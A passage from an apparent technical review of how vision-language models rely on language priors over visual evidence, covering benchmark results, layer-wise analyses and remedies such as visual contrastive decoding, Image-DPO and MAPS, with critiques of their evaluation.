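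Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66% on the altered illusions and 43% on the originals, while the other four models did much better on the originals than on the altered versions.

The models' priors also differ somewhat. When Ma and colleagues compared six models' answers without images, agreement was below 80%. A test that uses the same expected answer for every model will therefore misjudge some responses, because a model may give an unusual answer that it would have guessed without the image.

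The models tend to have trouble with the same topics. All 24 had their highest PAR on scientific and mathematical questions, and nearly all had their lowest on questions about the physical properties of objects. The figures for each topic are less reliable than this ranking. GPT-5.5's topic figures average 19%, well below its overall figure of 26%, and no plausible mix of topics seems to reconcile the topic and overall figures for every model. Zhang's measure of sensitivity to blurring gives weaker evidence of similarity, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 between models from different families and 0.51 within a family.

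The effect of model size is less clear. Ma and colleagues write that larger models don't resist their priors better, but their table mostly shows the opposite. PAR falls from 51.5% to 30.0% between the 2- and 38-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5, and from 63.2% to 37.0% between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL. *VLind-Bench* (2024), an earlier test with pictures that contradict common sense, also found less reliance on priors in models with larger language components. Vo and colleagues found the reverse on their pictures, where larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. A larger model may know more firmly how many legs a dog has without being better at noticing an extra one.

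The newest models in these studies still make such errors, but less often. Vo and colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5.5 did much better on ViSiP-Bench than most of the open models, but that benchmark differs too much from Vo and colleagues' for the two results to show progress. Some tests were already fairly easy for the older GPT-4o, which scored 89.4% on *VLind-Bench*. Stronger models than any of these have since been released.

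### Strong priors or weak perception

As with VQA-CP, a wrong answer can come from a strong prior or from weak visual evidence. If a model fails to detect a dog's fifth leg, its best guess is "four", so even a high rate of expected answers doesn't show which of the two caused the errors.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals, and it was right 95% of the time. A classifier using the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time. But the full model scored 50%, answering "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Information about the number of legs seems to have still been present in the last layer without affecting the answer.

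The classifier may have had an easier task than counting. It was trained on more than 5,000 images from the same generator, which had edited the five-legged animals to add a leg, so it might have learned to detect traces of the editing. Vo and colleagues also tried plain pictures of four or five rectangles, which have no such traces and no familiar count. On these, the classifier scored 99% and the full model about 66%. The full model did better when there was no familiar count, but it was still poor at telling four shapes from five.

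Removing the backgrounds from the altered pictures in the main test raised the five large models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. The backgrounds must therefore have encouraged the models to give the expected answer. But more than a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor expected, compared with about 7% before. Many of these are presumably ordinary counting errors that the expected answers had concealed.

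Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe, lowered accuracy by another 4.5 points on average. This supports the role of prior knowledge, because the details to be counted were just as visible as before. Two other results, however, point to weak perception. The models scored 18% on shoe logos but only 0.4% on car logos, which are much smaller in the picture. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which had special training in counting, averaged 36%, about twice the average of the five general models.

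People did much better, so the details were usually visible. Their scores under time limits ranged from about 45% to 96%, and they could count the legs almost perfectly in two seconds.

*VLind-Bench* tries to separate the explanations by checking a model's common-sense knowledge and its ability to recognize the objects before scoring its reliance on priors. LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B had similar raw scores on the language-prior questions, but after these checks LLaVA's score was nearly three times InstructBLIP's. But recognizing an object is easier than counting its parts, so a model that passes the recognition check may still perceive the relevant detail poorly.

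The evidence supports both language priors and poor vision as explanations. The strongest evidence for priors is that models scored below chance on altered illusions, since poor vision alone would lead to guessing. For the counting tasks, the studies don't establish how many of the expected answers came from a prior overriding good visual evidence.

### How these priors differ from those of 2018

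Early VQA models learned which answers were common in one dataset, such as "tennis" for questions about sport, and researchers could reverse that prior by rearranging the data. The belief that dogs have four legs doesn't depend on any VQA dataset. A VLM could have learned it from web text, ordinary photographs of dogs, or both, and none of these tests identifies the source.

The newer priors can also be much stronger. A model needs little visual evidence to overcome a prior of 41%, like the one for "tennis" in VQA v1. But if only one dog in a million had five legs, a model that weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule would need a picture that favored five legs by more than a million to one. A clear photograph might provide this, but an apparent fifth leg that could be a tail or a shadow would not.

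Not all of these expectations are language priors in the sense of P(A|Q). ViLP comes closest, because GPT-4o could give the expected answer from the question alone. ViSiP-Bench also measures the guess without the image, although the answer options can influence it. In the leg-counting test, the question doesn't name the animal, so the model must recognize a dog in the image before it can expect four legs. That resembles the rules that Dancette and colleagues found in VQA v2, which combined words in the question with objects in the image. In the patterned grids, the expected answer comes from the neighboring cells rather than outside knowledge, and 56% of the models' errors matched it.

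The old and new priors therefore have different sources, but both can lead a model to recognize the general subject and give the usual answer without using the detail that makes that answer wrong. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that answers "four" without counting a dog's legs will be right about nearly every dog, but it would be unreliable for inspecting products in a factory, where the purpose is to find the rare item with a missing or extra part.

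## Reducing reliance on language priors in large pretrained models

Most debiasing methods from 2018 to 2021 were applied to small models during VQA training. Developers who want to correct a VLM usually start with one that is already trained. They can change how it turns its internal scores into an answer, or fine-tune it further.

### Where the image loses its influence

Zhou and colleagues tried to locate the failure in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose language decoder has 36 layers. They used Vo and colleagues' pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a three-legged ostrich. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on pictures from this collection raised its accuracy on them from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then transplanted layers from the copy into the original model. Accuracy rose most when they increased the number of final layers transplanted from 14 to 20. Transplanting only middle layers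 raised it to 24.3%. These results locate the failure only roughly, because layers from two different models may not work well together.

They also trained a small classifier at each layer of the unmodified model to predict the correct count from its internal state. When the model wrongly gave the usual count, a classifier at some intermediate layer favored the correct one in 49.8% of cases (62.5% for the 7B version), before the usual count replaced it in later layers. So in about half of the failures, the model's internal state contained the right information, but its answer didn't reflect it. The other half could be failures of perception.

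To test cause and effect, Zhou and colleagues ran the model on an original picture but replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the altered picture. Swaps before about layer 21 had little effect on the answer. The effect more than tripled at layer 27, almost entirely in the attention step, which combines information from different parts of the input. Even a swap at the last layer, which carries over the full effect of altering the picture, typically raised the odds of the new count over the usual one by only about 35%.

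The swap changed the state only at the last token of the prompt. Later layers could still draw on the original picture through attention, which might cancel an early swap, so the test is better evidence that the late layers matter than that the early ones don't. Zhou and colleagues ran it only on the 3B model, though they found a similar late link between internal states and answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that intermediate layers often fail to retrieve the visual information, whereas in the revised version they emphasize that the information is often there but has little influence until the late layers.

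*When Words Speak Louder than Images* adds that a model can recognize the right answer without rejecting the wrong one. In one photograph, women are playing soccer and men are playing volleyball, and the model must complete a sentence about what the women are playing. The researchers also asked Gemma 3 4B yes/no questions about such pictures. When the model's completion repeated the error it had made without the image, it still confirmed true relationships 87.5% of the time, but it rejected false ones, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time. When the image had corrected its completion, it confirmed true relationships 94.4% of the time and rejected false ones 59.8% of the time. A general tendency to answer "yes" probably explains some of the low rejection rates, but not the difference between the two groups.

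If so, directing more attention to the image may not be enough. When Ma and colleagues increased the attention weights of all image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model's PAR, the rate at which it sticks to its wrong text-only guess, fell only from 42.7% to 42.1%.

### Contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, changed the final scores instead. Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model twice for each word, once with the true image V and once with a copy V′ obscured by random noise. It then favors words that the true image supports more than the noisy one does:

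new score(a) = s(a | V) + α [s(a | V) − s(a | V′)].

Here s is the model's score for a word before conversion to a probability, and α sets the strength of the contrast. In terms of probabilities,

p_new(a) ∝ p(a | V)^(1+α) / p(a | V′)^α.

One of Leng and colleagues' examples is a black banana. As they added noise to the picture, the model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". The table uses invented numbers for two of these answers, with α = 1.

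| Answer | True image (%) | Noisy image (%) | Calculation | New probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 60 | 90 | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 20 |
| "black" | 40 | 10 | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 80 |

If the model's predictions from the noisy image match the prior exactly, the method keeps that prior and counts the image's evidence 1 + α times. In the example, the prior favors "yellow" over "black" by 9:1, and the image's evidence favors "black" by 6:1. With α = 1, the evidence counts twice, which favors "black" by 36:9, or 4:1.

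The method fails if the noise has a different effect. For example, if the noisy picture makes "yellow" and "black" equally likely, the same calculation raises "yellow" from 60% to 69%, although the banana is black.

VCD also discards any word whose probability with the true image is less than a tenth of the top word's. This plausibility constraint prevents the contrast from promoting absurd words. Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. They reported that F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by up to 7.4 points on POPE's yes/no questions about objects.

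### Why the gains on POPE mislead

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that VCD mostly made models answer "yes" more often. Half of the correct answers in the POPE benchmark are "yes". On one part of POPE, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, closer to half, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. VCD favored "yes" because it subtracts the model's scores for noisy images, and those images made the model answer "no".

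Yin and colleagues built sham methods for comparison, as Teney and colleagues had done for VQA-CP. One of these answers "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. It scored 89.6% on the first part of POPE, a point above VCD.

The plausibility constraint explains much of the remaining gain. Leng and colleagues sampled the model's answers according to their probabilities. If "no" has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, sampling gives "yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. Yin and colleagues applied the constraint without the contrast to LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of POPE questions. It accounted for over half of VCD's gain on one set and more than 90% on the other two. When the model always chose its most probable answer, VCD lowered the model's score on the general benchmark MME and raised the share of captions with an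 invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

Some later variants perform better. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided both yes/no questions and the constraint by asking which of five objects was in a photograph. They chose most of the wrong options by how often they occur in similar scenes. ICD alters the instruction instead of the image, while SID and AvisC alter the model's internal representation of the image. All figures are percent accuracy on questions with one correct option, and α = 1 unless stated.

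| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B, α = 3 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 71.1 | 71.1 | 87.2 | 47.2 | 21.8 |
| VCD | 69.2 | 63.3 | 85.1 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| ICD | 77.5 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 41.7 | 12.8 |
| SID | 81.5 | 77.2 | 93.0 | 50.1 | 31.6 |
| AvisC | 83.1 | 87.2 | 91.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |

VCD lowered accuracy on all four models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its contrast favored the correct object on only 41.6% of the questions, so strengthening it worsened the results. SID corrected 288 errors but introduced 81 new ones, while AvisC corrected 255 and introduced 15. AvisC also improved results on yes/no questions, though by much less, from 83.1% to 84.5%, and this gain did not come simply from answering "yes" more often.

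Contrastive methods also have practical drawbacks. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) points out that they need two passes through the model for every word and that their effect fades over long answers. *ClearSight* (2025) adds that subtracting the prior can make the text less coherent. Researchers continue to change the comparison image. *Mask What Matters* (2026), for example, removes the most salient visual evidence instead of adding noise everywhere.

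### Training against the text-only answer

Fine-tuning can strengthen a VLM's language prior. In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) tracked the probability LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to the desired responses during instruction tuning, which teaches a VLM to follow requests about images. This probability rose almost as much without the image as with it. During preference training, which teaches a model to favor a better response over a worse one, the gain without the image was even larger.

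Chen and Li take this as the root of language bias. But the image's contribution is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so equal gains leave it unchanged. Some of the text-only gain may also come from harmless learning, such as how long an answer should be.

Their remedy adds a penalty based on

B = log [p_new(response | text) / p_old(response | text)],

where p_old comes from the model before this stage of training. During instruction tuning, the penalty keeps B near zero, and during preference training a stronger version pushes it below zero. With the first penalty, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 35.7% to 37.2% on MMMU and from 33.6% to 33.9% on MMStar, and fell slightly on one other general benchmark. Chen and Li also report that the second penalty cut the model's hallucination rate on MMHalBench by 27%. These benchmarks don't specifically test images that contradict a prior, and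 all the models were versions of LLaVA.

### Preference training on good and corrupted images

Ordinary preference training keeps the image fixed and varies the response, so a model may be able to tell the better response from the text alone. According to *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026), a method called mDPO pioneered the use of altered images as the worse examples. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, which introduced the ViLP benchmark, presents a version called Image-DPO. It keeps the question and answer fixed and corrupts the image by blurring, pixelating or editing it. For each image I, let

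r(I) = p_new(answer | question, I) / p_old(answer | question, I).

The training loss is

L = −log σ(α [r(I_good) − r(I_bad)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function. (Standard preference training uses the logarithms of these ratios.) If the model becomes more confident in an answer because of the question alone, both ratios rise together and the loss doesn't fall. To reduce the loss, the model has to respond differently to the two images.

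The researchers had each VLM write questions and answers for newly generated images, then corrupted the images. The table shows the results in percent. ViLP scores are for the unexpected images with the misleading fact included, NaturalBench scores are for whole groups, and MM-Vet is a general test.

| Model | ViLP, unexpected | NaturalBench groups | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.7 → 34.2 | 12.7 → 14.2 | 31.1 → 32.3 |
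| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3 → 38.2 | 14.8 → 17.2 | 36.1 → 37.5 |
| Cambrian-8B | 8.7 → 20.8 | 19.4 → 20.0 | 51.4 → 51.7 |

The gains on LLaVA are small but consistent. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 4.5-point gain means 27 more correct answers on ViLP's 600 unexpected images. Ordinary preference training with the same corruptions reached only 31%, so the objective itself seems to help. Cambrian's larger gain is harder to interpret because, before the training, it failed to answer in one word as instructed on 62% of the questions, and many of those answers were otherwise right. Following that instruction more often could account for much of its improvement.

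Like Teney and colleagues' random-image penalty, the method risks lowering the probability of an answer that is still the best guess from a blurred picture.

### Rewarding correct answers

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* tests a more general remedy on Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favors those that are correct and properly formatted. They left the image encoder unchanged and trained a separate set of small additions to the language layers for each of the paper's four kinds of rewritten question.

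Accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points on the 100 held-out images. On questions written from the image alone, it rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. The researchers also tested the models on a mixture of questions from six other benchmarks and 40 items from ViLP, where the original model scored 40.9% and the four trained versions scored 49% to 58%. They regard this second test as free of the formatting problem because the reward didn't target it. But a model that has learned to present its answers properly can do so on new questions too, and both tests used the same answer-extraction rule.

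The gains are large, but higher accuracy with an image doesn't show that a model relies less on the text, because the model may also have become better at reasoning. Testing the trained versions on matched pairs of images would help distinguish these two explanations.

The same paper shows that including worked examples in the prompt, which were other questions about the same image with their correct answers, can raise accuracy by 8 to 18.5 points. This gain shows that the harder questions are answerable, but a user who already had such answers would need the model less.

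### Teaching the model about exceptions

Ma and colleagues try to weaken the prior itself. Their method, MAPS, first asks a model multiple-choice questions without images to find its strongest expectations, and keeps those where the model gives one of ten options a probability above 90%. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes 20 sentences about real exceptions to each expectation, and the model trains on these sentences. This makes the model less certain, so weaker visual evidence can change its answer. MAPS doesn't directly teach the model to use images, because the training data is text.

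They compared MAPS with other remedies on Qwen3-VL-8B. The Post-hoc method penalizes answers that the model would give for an empty image, and NaPO is a form of preference training. The first two columns show ViSiP-Bench scores, and a dash means no score was available.

| Remedy | PAR (%) | Correct (%) | MMMU-Pro (%) | MMStar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 51.3 | 55.9 | 70.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.7 | 43.1 | – | – |
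| VCD | 39.2 | 55.5 | – | – |
| NaPO | 37.1 | 57.3 | 49.5 | 66.5 |
| MAPS | 35.1 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 |
| Post-hoc | 32.1 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 56.2 |

Prompting the model to reason step by step made it follow its prior more often. Post-hoc did best on ViSiP-Bench, although Ma and colleagues write that MAPS had the strongest improvement in PAR. But Post-hoc lowered the model's scores on the two ordinary benchmarks by about 14 points each, a tradeoff similar to that of some debiasing methods on VQA-CP. MAPS lowered the model's score on MMStar by 1.6 points and raised it on MMMU-Pro by 0.9.

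### Applying the lessons of VQA-CP

Ma and colleagues chose the 90% threshold for MAPS after comparing several values on ViSiP-Bench, MMMU-Pro and MMStar, which they also used to evaluate the method. A 50% threshold would have lowered PAR to 33.1%, but it would also have lowered the MMMU-Pro score to 50.9%. They then applied the same settings to six other models without further tuning. PAR fell by 3.4 to 8.1 points and no ordinary score changed by more than 0.9 points, so the gain probably doesn't depend on tuning to one model. These results don't show that MAPS would help on another test of priors, which matters because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the training sentences and the scenarios behind ViSiP-Bench.

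A test made up only of exceptions can also reward a model for avoiding the expected answer, as VQA-CP did. On ViSiP-Bench, a program could rule out the answer a model guesses without the image and choose at random among the other three options. Its PAR would be zero, and it would be right on a third of the questions that count, compared with 25.4% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B with the image and 29.8% after MAPS. PAR alone is therefore not enough to judge a remedy. VCD's four-point gain on ViSiP-Bench is also weak evidence that VCD helps models use images, since VCD lowered accuracy in *CONCOR*.

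The most direct way to check whether a method does harm is to test the same questions with images that match the expected answer. Image-DPO passes this check on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where accuracy on ViLP's expected images rose from 71.3% to 75.0%. The evidence for MAPS is less direct. Its stable scores on ordinary benchmarks suggest that it doesn't do much damage, but those benchmarks don't separate questions where the prior is right from the rest.

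Researchers have also tested some remedies more widely than others. They have tried VCD on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen models, and MAPS on the InternVL, Qwen and LLaVA families. They have tried Image-DPO on LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian, Chen and Li's penalties only on LLaVA models, and the reinforcement learning only on Qwen3.5-4B. The largest model in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how well any of the remedies would work on the much larger models that most people use.
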